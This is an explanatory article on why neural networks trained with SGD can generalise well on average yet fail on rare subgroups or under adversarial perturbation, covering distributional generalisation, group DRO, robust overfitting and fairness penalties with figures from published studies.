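# Why models trained with SGD can behave differently in training and at test: robustness and subgroup performance

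## What can differ between training and test?

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a computer fits to examples. An image classifier, for example, takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns a probability for each possible label. Its developers fit the parameters to a training set of labelled examples, then measure the model's accuracy on a test set of labelled examples that they didn't use for fitting. The test set stands in for the inputs that the model will receive later. When accuracy on the two sets is close, practitioners say that the model generalises.

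Neural networks mostly generalise in this sense, often better than older statistical theory suggests. But a network with good average accuracy over the whole test set may still do far worse on new examples of some rare kind than it did on the training examples of that kind. It may also label a photograph correctly but mislabel an altered copy that looks the same to a person.

### Fitting a network to data

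Training starts from a loss function ℓ(θ; x, y), which measures how bad the output of a model with parameters θ is on the input x when the right label is y. For classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. The developer would like a low expected loss over the whole distribution from which inputs come. Since nobody knows that distribution, she minimises the average over the N examples at hand:

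L(θ) = (1/N) · [ℓ(θ; x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(θ; x_N, y_N)]

This recipe is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) write in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that ERM has been very successful at finding classifiers with small expected loss, but that the resulting models often fail on deliberately chosen inputs.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual way to carry ERM out. At each step the computer draws a small random batch B of training examples and works out the gradient of the batch's average loss L_B, which is the direction in which that loss rises fastest. It then moves the parameters a little the other way:

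θ ← θ − η ∇L_B(θ)

The learning rate η scales the step. Researchers often use the name SGD to include Adam, a method that rescales each parameter's step using a running record of past gradients. For example, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "stochastic gradient descent" for the training of both an image network and BERT, a language model that practitioners normally tune with Adam. "Standard SGD" here means training with SGD in this broad sense, without added privacy noise or unusually strong regularisation. Regularisation is anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, such as a penalty on large parameters.

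Today's networks are usually overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit every training example. Fitting the training set with zero error is called interpolation. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) describe this practice as routine and apparently harmless for ordinary accuracy. Classical statistics gives reason to expect otherwise, because a model flexible enough to fit everything will also fit chance patterns in its sample.

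*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports a typical case. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, labelled 100% of the training images and 93.81% of the test images correctly. The difference of 6.19 percentage points is the generalisation gap in accuracy. One can compute such a gap for any quantity measurable on both sets. A small gap does not necessarily mean a good model, because a classifier that guesses at random has almost no gap.

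### Accuracy within a subgroup

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) gives the example of a network trained to distinguish cows from camels in photographs, where cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. The network can reach a high average accuracy by relying on the ground, but it will then fail on cows on sand and camels on grass. The animal is called the core feature because it determines the label, and the ground is called a spurious feature because it matches the label in most training examples without determining it.

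Researchers measure such failures by dividing the data into groups beforehand. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) follows the common convention of defining one group for each combination of label and spurious attribute. Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by combining photographs of birds with landscape backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. Its two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. Subgroup accuracy is the accuracy within one group, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four.

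An average can hide a collapse in a small group, as a short calculation shows. If group g makes up a share q_g of the data and the model's accuracy within it is A_g, then average accuracy is

A = q₁A₁ + q₂A₂ + … + q_mA_m

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time in every group, and one group makes up 1% of the data. If accuracy in that group falls by 50 points, to 45%, average accuracy falls by 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 points, to 94.5%. A developer comparing two training runs could easily attribute a change of that size to chance.

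In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, blond men account for 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, or 0.85%. Sagawa and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on a hair-colour task was 99.9% in training and 41.1% at test. If the worst group is blond men, as it usually is on this task, this drop of almost 59 points lowers average accuracy by about half a point.

A small group can have a large gap even when the average gap is small. Suppose the model interpolates, so that no group can do better at test than in training. By the same sum, if the average gap is G, the gap in group g can be anything up to G/q_g. For a group of 1% and an average gap of one point, that limit is 100 points, so the average doesn't constrain the group's gap at all.

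Accuracy on small groups is also hard to measure. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) deliberately used little data, with 800 training images and 200 validation images, which developers use to choose between versions of a model. Each rare group had 8 training images and 2 validation images, so its validation accuracy could only be 0, 50 or 100%. Even the study's hair-colour test set of more than 20,000 images had just 165 from the rare group, enough to estimate accuracy to within seven or eight percentage points either way.

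### Accuracy under attack

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to cause an error. The most common definition of "small" limits how much each pixel value can change. For CIFAR-10, the usual limit is 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each image has 3,072 such values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so an attacker can combine these small changes in a great many ways.

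Write B(x) for the set of all permitted versions of the image x. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define the robust error of a classifier f as

P[there is an x′ in B(x) with f(x′) ≠ y]

and robust accuracy is one minus this probability. A single misclassified version is enough to count the whole image as a failure. One might object that a changed image could deserve a changed label. At these limits the objection has little force: Yang and colleagues found that any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, about seven times what the attacker may use.

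Nobody can check every permitted version, so in practice researchers run an attack. The simplest takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, holding the parameters fixed, and moves every pixel by the full allowance ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓℓ(θ; x, y))

Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, that reached 99.2% accuracy on clean test images. This one-step attack, with a limit of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, reduced its accuracy to 6.4%. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger attack that takes many smaller steps and moves the image back within the limit whenever a step takes it outside. Accuracy measured under any such attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because an attack can fail even when a harmful version of the image exists. Figures from different attacks or limits are therefore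 not directly comparable.

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which each step perturbs the batch to raise the loss, then updates the parameters on the perturbed images. This helps a great deal, but models still do worse on attacked inputs than on clean ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects 98 defended CIFAR-10 models for the usual limit on perturbation size. The most robust has 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under a strong suite of attacks.

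### Three comparisons

Writers on these failures make three comparisons that are easy to confuse. The generalisation gap is the difference in performance between training examples and fresh examples from the same distribution. The damage from an attack is the difference in performance between clean and attacked inputs, which one can measure on the training set alone. The effect of distribution shift is the difference in performance between the training distribution and a changed deployment distribution.

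Yang and colleagues tested models on CIFAR-10 with a ten-step PGD attack. Their measurements make it possible to separate the generalisation gap from the drop in accuracy caused by the attack.

| Training method | Clean, training set | Clean, test set | Attacked, training set | Attacked, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |

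The ordinary network has no robust accuracy on either its training images or new ones, so its train–test gap in robust accuracy is zero. The gap for ordinary training also stayed below one point on the other image collections in the study. Ordinary training does not always leave robust accuracy near zero, though. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.1, two ordinarily trained networks still classified 59.83% and 86.01% of their test images correctly under attack.

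The train–test gap in robustness appears mainly after adversarial training. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstands the attack on 93.45% of training images but only 43.51% of test images. Two years earlier, Schmidt and colleagues had reported a similar gap in a network that fitted its CIFAR-10 training set even under attack but reached 47% robust accuracy on test images. Part of the gap develops late in training, when robust test accuracy falls while robust training accuracy still rises. Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting.

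More recent methods show much smaller gaps. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo et al., 2026) reports gaps for its own method of 2.86 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.72 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. A gap is informative only alongside the training and test accuracies. On CIFAR-10, the method's robust test accuracy was only 54.56% under a stronger attack, so the network was presumably also far from fitting its training set under attack.

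Distribution shift is a separate matter, as a medical example from Delzer and Bender shows. Suppose one hospital mostly does preventive screening, so most of its tissue slides are healthy, while another specialises in breast cancer. The two hospitals' slides also differ in tint. A network trained on both can learn to tell the hospitals apart by colour instead of recognising cancer. Its average performance on new slides from the same two hospitals, in the same proportions, will not reveal the mistake, because the tint still predicts the diagnosis. Testing the network on slides from a third hospital may well reveal it.

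Their experiment with real slides of this kind also shows how the comparisons get mixed. In the training and validation data, 98% of each class had the tint that went with it. Average accuracy was 99.0% on the validation slides and 55.3% on the test slides. Most of that fall comes from distribution shift, since the test set contained all four combinations of tint and diagnosis in equal numbers, which raised each rare combination from 1% of the data to 25%. The average would have dropped steeply even if accuracy within every group had stayed as it was on fresh slides in the old proportions. The generalisation gap shows up within the groups, where accuracy doesn't depend on the proportions of the test set. The network labelled every training slide correctly, including those in the rare groups, but was right on 9.2% of test slides in the worst group.

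### The question

Most of what follows concerns the generalisation gap, with the data distribution held fixed. In *What You See is What You Get*, Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) write that standard SGD brings average loss on training and test data close together, but subgroup performance and robustness can still differ drastically between the two. They prefer training that ensures distributional generalisation, meaning that a model's whole behaviour is similar on training and test data.

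A model can generalise well on average and still fail in these ways. A rare group has too little weight to change the average much. Clean accuracy depends only on the model's outputs on the original images, so it can be high even if the model misclassifies slightly altered versions of them. Schmidt and colleagues note that adversarial examples can coexist with good ordinary generalisation as long as they are rare under the data distribution. Once a network interpolates the training set, its training accuracy doesn't reveal these failures either, because it is 100% in every group.

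An overparameterised network has many parameter settings that fit the training data perfectly, and these can differ widely in how they classify a new image of a waterbird on land. This makes failure at test possible, but it does not explain why SGD so often finds settings that do well on average and badly on the rare group, or why adversarial training so often produces robustness that holds on the training images and fails on new ones.

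## How can a model's whole behaviour be compared between training and test?

Comparing accuracies one at a time (overall, by group, under attack) reveals only the differences a developer has thought to look for. A more general approach treats a model's behaviour on its training examples as one probability distribution and its behaviour on new examples as another, then measures the distance between them. Researchers have defined this distance in two ways, only one of which detects a loss of robustness.

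### The mislabelled cats

In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) labelled each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images "animal" or "object". They then relabelled each cat as "object" with probability 30%. Cats are a tenth of the images, so about 3% of all labels were wrong. They trained a WideResNet, a standard image network, on these labels until it fitted all of them, including the wrong ones.

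The network called roughly 30% of the test cats objects, matching the error rate in the training labels for cats, even though 97% of all training labels were right. Its predictions for the other classes were largely unaffected. It had apparently learned to separate cats from other animals, although the labels did not distinguish a cat from a dog.

The most accurate classifier would call every new cat an animal, since 70% of the training cats carry that label. The network instead behaves more as if it drew a label at random for each cat, with the odds found in the training set. Suppose we relabel the test cats by the same random procedure. A network that independently calls 30% of them objects will disagree with the new labels on 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cats, whereas always answering "animal" would be wrong on 30%. The network matches every training label for cats, so its accuracy on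 cats, measured against the noisy labels, has a generalisation gap of 42 points, while the share of cats it calls objects has almost none.

### A definition by test functions

Nakkiran and Bansal describe this kind of match with test functions. A test function T takes an input x and the model's output f(x) and returns a number between 0 and 1. One example returns 1 if x is a cat and f(x) is "object", and 0 otherwise. Its average is about 0.03 on the training images and about 0.03 on the test images. A model satisfies distributional generalisation for a family of test functions if, for every T in the family,

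average of T(x, f(x)) on training examples ≈ average of T(x, f(x)) on fresh examples

If the family contains only the function that returns 1 when f(x) is wrong, this is ordinary generalisation. If it contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the largest difference between the two averages is the total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = max over T of |E_P[T] − E_Q[T]|

Here P is the distribution of the pairs (x, f(x)) for training examples, and Q is the distribution of the same pairs for new examples. Both include the randomness in drawing the training set and in training the model on it. The distance is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

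Even the largest family of functions imposes only a weak requirement on an interpolating network when the task has no label noise. The network's outputs on the training set are the right labels, so P is the distribution of inputs with their labels. The function that returns 1 when f(x) differs from the right label has an average of 0 under P, and its average under Q is the test error. No function separates the two distributions better, because the pairs (x, f(x)) and (x, y) are the same wherever the network is right. The total variation distance therefore equals the expected test error, which is about 0.06 for the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with 93.81% test accuracy, if that network is typical of its training procedure. A network that is accurate on average thus satisfies this definition fairly well, whichever inputs it gets wrong.

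### Feature calibration

The definition is more informative when labels are noisy or the model is poor. Nakkiran and Bansal propose that a pattern in the training labels reappears at test if it concerns kinds of input that the same type of model could learn to recognise.

To state this precisely, let L divide the inputs into kinds, for example the ten CIFAR-10 classes. L is an ε-distinguishable feature if a model of the given type, trained on n examples labelled by L, gives the right kind for a fresh example with probability at least 1 − ε. The feature calibration conjecture is that an interpolating model of that type, trained on n examples for any task with a "natural" distribution, satisfies

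TV( (L(x), f(x)), (L(x), y) ) ≤ ε

for every such L. On fresh inputs, then, the model should give each label to each kind of input about as often as the data do, even if it often picks the wrong individuals.

Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments mostly agree with this. When they relabelled CIFAR-10 images of one class as another with probability p, the network mislabelled a share of that class close to p at test. For the most accurate classifier, that share would have jumped from 0 to 100% at p = ½. AlexNet, an early image network, labels only 56.5% of ImageNet test images correctly, but it tells dogs from other things with 98.4% accuracy. Terriers are 22.4% of the dogs, and AlexNet labels 20.9% of the dogs as terriers. Decision trees, which classify by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, also reproduced label noise on a DNA-sequence task.

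The conjecture may even hold for single inputs. In a preliminary experiment, Nakkiran and Bansal trained 100 classifiers, each on a random sample of 5,000 handwritten digits, after relabelling each zero as a one with probability 40%. For each test digit, they compared the distribution of the 100 predictions with the distribution of its noisy labels. The average total variation distance between the two was only 0.036.

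Nakkiran and Bansal proved feature calibration for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example. Since the classifier can recognise L, the new input and its neighbour are of the same kind except with probability ε. Replacing the input's kind with its neighbour's therefore changes the joint distribution of kind and predicted label by at most ε. The predicted label is the neighbour's own label, so the pair is now the neighbour's kind and label. If the neighbour of a random input is distributed like a random input up to a small distance δ, this pair follows the data distribution up to δ. The total distance is then at most ε + δ. Nakkiran and Bansal suggest, as an intuition and not a theorem, that networks may be "local" in a similar way.

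The formal conjecture is weaker than the cat experiment suggests. The WideResNet has an error of about 4% on the ten original classes, so with these classes as L, the conjecture bounds the distance by 0.04. The share of all images that are cats classified as objects should then be within 0.04 of 0.03. Since cats are a tenth of the data, the conjecture allows any error rate among them from 0 to 70%, and the observed match is much closer than that.

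Some models do not reproduce the noise. A simple fully connected network, with an error of about 37% on the original classes, does not distinguish cats from dogs well enough to treat them differently. A network whose training stops early has not yet fitted the wrong labels, so it does not repeat them at test either, although its patterns of error on training and test images stay close throughout training. Ensembles that take a majority vote of several models also violate the conjecture. If each model labels a cat as an object 30% of the time, the ensemble will nearly always label it as an animal.

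Later theory supports the idea in some settings and contradicts it in others. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) calls overfitting "tempered" when a model fits noisy labels and its test error is worse than optimal but better than chance. In its experiments, the test error of interpolating networks rose with the noise and levelled off above zero as the training set grew. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves such behaviour for deep networks with binary weights, though not for networks that SGD finds. But *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves that test error scales with the share of wrong labels when the inputs have few dimensions, and approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows. In high dimensions, the network therefore fits the wrong labels without repeating them on new inputs, which is good for accuracy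 but contradicts feature calibration. The conjecture could still hold if such data does not count as "natural", but Nakkiran and Bansal do not define that word.

### Agreement between two networks

Nakkiran and Bansal also make a conjecture about pairs of classifiers, which they call the agreement property. Train two classifiers f₁ and f₂ in the same way on separate training sets. Then, for many types of classifier,

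P[f₁(x) = f₂(x)] ≈ P[f₁(x) = y]

on fresh inputs: the two agree with each other about as often as either agrees with the truth. This is not obvious. If both have a test error of e, they could disagree on anything from none of the inputs, if they make the same errors, to a share 2e, if they err on different inputs. The link with distributional generalisation is the test function that returns 1 when f₁(x) equals a given label. If the outputs of f₂ are distributed like the true labels, replacing y by f₂(x) should leave its average unchanged.

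*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of test inputs on which two networks disagree is close to their average test error, even when both train on the same data and differ only in their random starting weights or the order of examples. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images, networks with different starting weights had an average test error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of test images. When the networks also trained on separate data, their average test error was 33.6% and they disagreed on 34.8% of test images. A developer can therefore estimate test error from unlabelled inputs by training a second network.

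Jiang and colleagues also proved that the equality holds on average whenever the collection of possible training runs is calibrated. For example, among inputs where 70% of runs choose a given label, that label must be right 70% of the time. In a task with two labels, if a share q of the runs choose the first label on certain inputs, two random runs disagree on each of those inputs with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). By calibration, a share q of these inputs have the first label, and a random run is wrong on them with probability 1 − q. It is wrong on the remaining share, 1 − q, with probability q, so its error across all these inputs is also 2q(1 − q).

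This leaves open why the runs should be calibrated. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the method circular, since checking calibration on new data requires the labels that the method is meant to avoid needing. They also found that calibration gets worse as the networks disagree more, which is when a warning would be most useful. This is a strong objection to treating the equality as a guarantee, but agreement still seems to work as a rough guide to accuracy when calibration is poor. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared agreement with accuracy on two shifted image collections, and the rank correlation was higher on the one with the much larger calibration error (0.979 against 0.926).

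*On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (Jiang, Baek and Kolter, 2023) derives the equality without assuming calibration. In its simplified model, each input contains either a few common features or many rare ones, and networks learn features according to their frequency. Jiang, Baek and Kolter also used this model to find natural data distributions on which the equality fails, so whether it holds depends on the data as well as the training method.

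Agreement is also an average over all inputs. For a kernel classifier (a method that compares new inputs with all the training examples) trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Nakkiran and Bansal found that agreement and accuracy differed by only 0.8 points overall, but by an average of 13.3 points on individual images. These differences went in both directions, so they mostly cancelled out. If all training runs mistook the same blond men for dark-haired ones, they would agree perfectly on those photographs but have zero accuracy.

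### Test functions that depend on the parameters

In all of this, a test function depends on the model only through its output on the example itself. Kulynych and colleagues drop that restriction. Their test functions φ(z; θ) can depend in any way on the labelled example z = (x, y) and on the parameters θ. A training procedure satisfies δ-distributional generalisation if, for every φ with values between 0 and 1,

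|E[φ(z; θ)] for z from the training set − E[φ(z; θ)] for fresh z| ≤ δ

where both averages run over random training sets and the randomness of training. Equivalently, the total variation distance between the pairs (z, θ) in the two cases is at most δ.

Kulynych and colleagues use property functions to describe the behaviours that such a bound covers:

| Behaviour | Property of the example z and the parameters θ |
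|---|---|
| Loss in a subgroup G | ℓ(z; θ) if z belongs to G, otherwise 0 |
| Loss on corrupted inputs | ℓ(A(z); θ), where A distorts the input, for instance with random noise |
| Adversarial loss | ℓ(A_θ(z); θ), where A_θ(z) is an adversarial example for this particular model |
| Counterfactual fairness | f_θ(x′) − f_θ(x), where x′ is x with a different value of a sensitive attribute |

If the distributions of (z, θ) in training and at test differ by at most δ, then each of these properties also differs in distribution by at most δ, because applying the same function to two distributions cannot increase the difference between them.

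The nearest-neighbour classifier provably satisfies feature calibration, but its δ is about 1, the worst possible value. Its parameters are its stored training examples, so φ can be chosen to return 1 if z is among them and 0 otherwise. This φ is always 1 on training examples and almost always 0 on fresh ones.

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network described earlier is a less artificial case. Its error on clean images is 0.16% in training and 16.49% at test, so the average of a test function T(x, f(x)) can differ by at most about 0.17 between the two. T(x, f(x)) depends only on the image and the network's output for it, but whether the network withstands an attack also depends on its outputs for altered copies of the image, which a function φ can include. The network's robust accuracy is about 50 points lower at test than in training, so δ must be at least about 0.50 if this network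 is typical.

The stronger definition is closely connected to privacy. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether an example was in the training set. If training and fresh examples are equally likely, the best possible guess is right with probability ½ + δ/2. For the network above, one could run an adversarial attack on each image and guess "training set" whenever the network withstands it, which would be right about 75% of the time.

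The definition averages over training runs, so opposite gaps can cancel. Kulynych and colleagues describe a useless procedure that satisfies the definition with δ = 0. Half the time the procedure returns a classifier that is right on every training example, and half the time it returns one that is wrong on every training example. The test error is near 50% in both cases, and the average training error is also 50%. Kulynych and colleagues therefore also define a strong version, which takes the absolute difference in each run before averaging.

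### What a bound on the whole implies for a small group

Neither definition gives much weight to a rare group. For example, blond men make up 0.85% of the data in CelebA, and we again assume that they are the worst group. If φ returns 1 for each blond man the network misclassifies and 0 for every other example, the collapse in their accuracy changes the average of φ by only 0.0085 × 0.588 ≈ 0.005, as little as it changed average accuracy. A procedure could therefore satisfy the definition with δ as small as 0.005 and still allow the whole collapse.

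The general rule follows in the same way. Let h(z; θ) be any behaviour with values between 0 and 1, such as being wrong or failing under attack, and let G be a group with share q of the data. Define φ as h for examples in G and 0 for all others. The average of φ is then q times the average of h within the group, both in training and at test, so

q · |average of h in G, training − average of h in G, test| ≤ δ

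and the gap within the group is at most δ/q. Unlike the earlier limit for accuracy, G/q_g, this one does not require an interpolating model, because δ already covers the function restricted to the group.

With δ = 0.01, the rule limits the gap to 4 points for a group that makes up a quarter of the data and to 10 points for one that makes up a tenth. For blond men the limit exceeds 100 points, so the rule allows any gap. To ensure a gap of at most 5 points for them, δ would have to be about 0.0004.

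Feature calibration has the same weakness. A classifier that never predicts "blond man" is right on 99.15% of the images, so the division into blond men and everyone else counts as distinguishable with ε = 0.0085 even if the model has learned nothing about the group. The group's share of the images, q, is also 0.0085, so ε/q is 1 and the conjecture is consistent with any behaviour on the group. It is informative only if ε is much smaller than q.

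Kulynych and colleagues avoid the division by q with a subgroup version of their definition, which applies the bound δ within each group, provided that the training set contains at least one member of that group. Differentially private training provably satisfies this version too. Because nobody can search through every φ, their experiments use the train–test gap in worst-group accuracy as a stand-in for δ, and they describe this gap as a lower bound. It is a lower bound for the subgroup version if the same group does worst in training and at test. For the original version, a gap in one group only shows that δ is at least q times that gap, which for blond men is less than a hundredth of the gap.

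## How large is the gap on small subgroups?

Sagawa and colleagues also found large gaps in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, besides the drop of almost 59 points on CelebA. In MultiNLI, a model reads two sentences and has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradicting sentences often contain negation words such as "never" or "nobody", so these words are a spurious feature. The three labels, each with or without a negation word, make six groups. In the smallest group, the second sentence follows from the first and contains a negation word.

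Sagawa and colleagues started from pretrained networks and continued training with ERM until the networks fitted the data:

| Dataset | Smallest group in training | Average, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.5% | 99.9% | 65.7% |

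The worst group's gap is about fifteen times the average gap on Waterbirds and eleven times on CelebA. On MultiNLI it is only twice as large, because the average gap is itself 17 points. CelebA has a larger worst-group gap than Waterbirds, even though its smallest group has 25 times as many examples. The tasks differ, so this is only weak evidence that a thousand minority examples are not enough to prevent a large gap when they make up only 1% of the data.

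### Optimising for the worst group

An obvious remedy is to train for the worst group directly. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the largest group loss. If L_g(θ) is the average training loss in group g, it looks for parameters that achieve

min over θ of [max over g of L_g(θ)]

This protects against any change in group proportions, because the loss on a mixture of groups can't exceed the worst group's loss. The method needs a group label for every training example, but not for test inputs.

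Sagawa and colleagues' version keeps a weight for each group. At each step it samples a group, raises that group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and takes an SGD step scaled by the group's weight. A group with a high loss therefore gains influence until its loss falls.

However, if the loss is zero on every training example, the average loss and the worst-group loss are both zero, so the ERM solution is already optimal for group DRO. In the experiments, group DRO with standard regularisation also reached near-perfect training accuracy in every group. Its worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% on CelebA, the same as for ERM, and 66.4% on MultiNLI, less than a point higher. On Waterbirds it was 76.9%, against 60.0% for ERM. Group DRO can therefore still help, because the two methods can reach different solutions even when the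 same solutions minimise both objectives.

### Two ways to fail

Sagawa and colleagues then kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, in two ways. The first was to strengthen the ℓ2 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. They raised λ from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. The second was to stop training early, after one pass through Waterbirds instead of 300, one pass through CelebA instead of 50, and three passes through MultiNLI instead of 20. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

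| Dataset and regularisation | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, strong ℓ2 | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, strong ℓ2 | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

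With ERM, the CelebA network has a similar worst-group test error with or without the strong penalty, but for different reasons. Without the penalty, worst-group error is 0.1% in training and 58.9% at test, so almost all of the test error comes from the generalisation gap. With it, worst-group error is 59.6% in training and rises to only 62.2% at test. The network can no longer fit all the training data, and errors on 1% of the data add very little to the average error. Its average test accuracy is 95.8%, slightly higher than without the penalty.

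Regularisation thus narrows the gap but doesn't make the network fit the minority. Group DRO does, and the two together raise worst-group test accuracy on CelebA from about 40% to 87%. Average accuracy drops by one to three points in most cases. On MultiNLI, only early stopping helped, and none of the seven ℓ2 penalty strengths that Sagawa and colleagues tried improved worst-group accuracy.

Some early-stopped networks are more accurate at test than in training, probably because their training accuracy is averaged over a pass through the data during which they were still improving.

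Group DRO can work even when the groups used in training don't exactly match those used in evaluation. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the attribute "male" with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups.

### Adjusting for group size

Even with regularisation, small groups generalise worse. In the Waterbirds network with group DRO and a strong penalty, the gap was 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an estimate of each group's gap to its loss:

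min over θ of max over g of [L_g(θ) + C/√n_g]

Here n_g is the number of training examples in the group, and the developer chooses C by trial and error. The form 1/√n_g comes from general bounds on generalisation, in which the gap shrinks with the square root of the sample size, and not from measuring the gap in the network being trained.

The added term is constant for each group, so it affects training only by changing which group counts as the worst. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land have 0.27 added to their average loss, while a group of 3,600 would have 0.03 added. Training then concentrates on the small group until its loss is about 0.23 lower than that of the large one. In ERM, the same terms would have no effect because they would only add a constant to the average loss.

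On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points. With C = 4 on Waterbirds, the small groups did better and the large ones did worse.

### Minorities of eight examples

The same pattern appears with far less data. Delzer and Bender trained networks from random starting weights in nine settings, eight of which had only eight training images in each rare group. In seven settings, the networks classified every training image correctly, but worst-group test accuracy ranged from 1.0% to 42.1%. The lowest value came from a smile-recognition task in which the opacity of an added watermark was correlated with the label.

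The other two networks already failed on their worst groups in training. One had a worst-group accuracy of 12.5% in training and 7.3% at test, and the other had 49.4% and 48.1%. They resemble the regularised ERM networks above. Delzer and Bender increased regularisation during training and kept the version with the best average validation accuracy, which may explain why these two networks never fitted their minority groups.

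They also tried to repair the trained networks. One method, deep feature reweighting, retrains only the last layer on a balanced set of examples. When that set had eight images from each of four groups, most networks already classified all 32 correctly, so there was hardly any loss to learn from. Worst-group accuracy on the two hair-colour tasks changed by less than three points. On ovarian-follicle images, the network initially classified only 81.6% of the balanced set correctly, and the method raised worst-group test accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%. The balanced set also had 93 images per group, so the remaining loss may not fully explain the improvement.

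Group DRO with strong regularisation gave mixed results on the finished networks. On one version of the tissue-slide task, it raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 53.9%, but it gained less than three points on either hair-colour task. Delzer and Bender attribute its limited success partly to the small initial loss and partly to the handful of minority examples, which can't represent a varied group. (Why networks can fit such examples without learning anything useful from them is the subject of the next section.)

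### Fairness that holds only in training

Research on fairness finds similar gaps in other quantities. Many fairness measures compare error rates between groups, and a common remedy is to penalise the difference in the training loss. A network that interpolates its training data makes no errors on that data in any group, so there is no difference to penalise.

*FRAPPE* (2023) shows that such a penalty can fail when few training examples have group labels. In an experiment on predicting income from census records, only 0.1% of the training data had them. The penalty soon removed the difference in false-positive rates on the training data, but the difference on test data kept growing. With plenty of group labels, the difference stayed low on both. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) found that the same penalty helped small networks but was almost useless on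 overparameterised ones. With effective regularisation, the large networks became fairer than the small ones, much as group DRO began to work once Sagawa and colleagues regularised it.

*Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) tested several penalties on chest X-rays. It compared men and women by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random image with a disease higher than a random image without it. Without a penalty, the average difference in AUC between the sexes was 0.002 in training and 0.047 at test. With a penalty meant to equalise the two sexes' error rates, it was still 0.002 in training but 0.087 at test, so the penalty seemed to widen the test gap.

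These figures are weaker evidence of a generalisation gap than they appear. The test set had only 234 images, which radiologists had labelled separately. On Cherepanova and colleagues' validation set of about 45,000 images, a random fifth of the original data, the average difference was 0.007 both with and without the penalty. AUC itself fell from about 0.95 in training to about 0.75 in validation, but almost equally for men and women.

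The face-recognition experiments are more convincing. A penalty on the difference in loss between men and women reduced the difference in accuracy on the training photographs, but barely changed it on new photographs of the same people. Another method, which required the network to separate women's faces more widely during training, reduced the difference in accuracy from 6.3 to 1.4 points on new photographs of people in the training set, but raised it from 4.2 to 8.1 points on people outside the training set.

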